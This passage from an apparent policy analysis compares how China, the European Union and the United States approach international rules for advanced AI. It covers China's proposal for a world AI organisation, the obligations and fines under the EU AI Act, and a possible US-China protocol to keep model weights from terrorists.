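China has been more willing to propose institutions. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose a world organisation for AI, according to a post on Völkerrechtsblog. The post argues for making the organisation a treaty-based body that could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. China's domestic frameworks call for testing advanced models for extreme risks before release and reporting serious incidents quickly. Supporting a new organisation does not commit China to any view of the no-harm rule.

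The European Union relies mainly on its own legislation. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply. The Act reaches American and Chinese developers because they want to sell in Europe, without requiring their home governments to accept any duty. It gives the EU less control over a model that a developer keeps for internal use, as at the start of case C. The EU is also the only one of the three that clearly supports due diligence as a legal duty in cyberspace.

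The three have the most in common on keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two governments would agree on a protocol to stop terrorists and similar groups from getting the most advanced models, according to GCSP. An agreement on this could begin with guarding model weights and reporting thefts, much as the nuclear convention began with guarding shipments. It would cover part of cases A and B, and neither government would have to concede that it already had an obligation to the other. Case D would be much harder to include, because China hosts the strongest developers of open-weight models.
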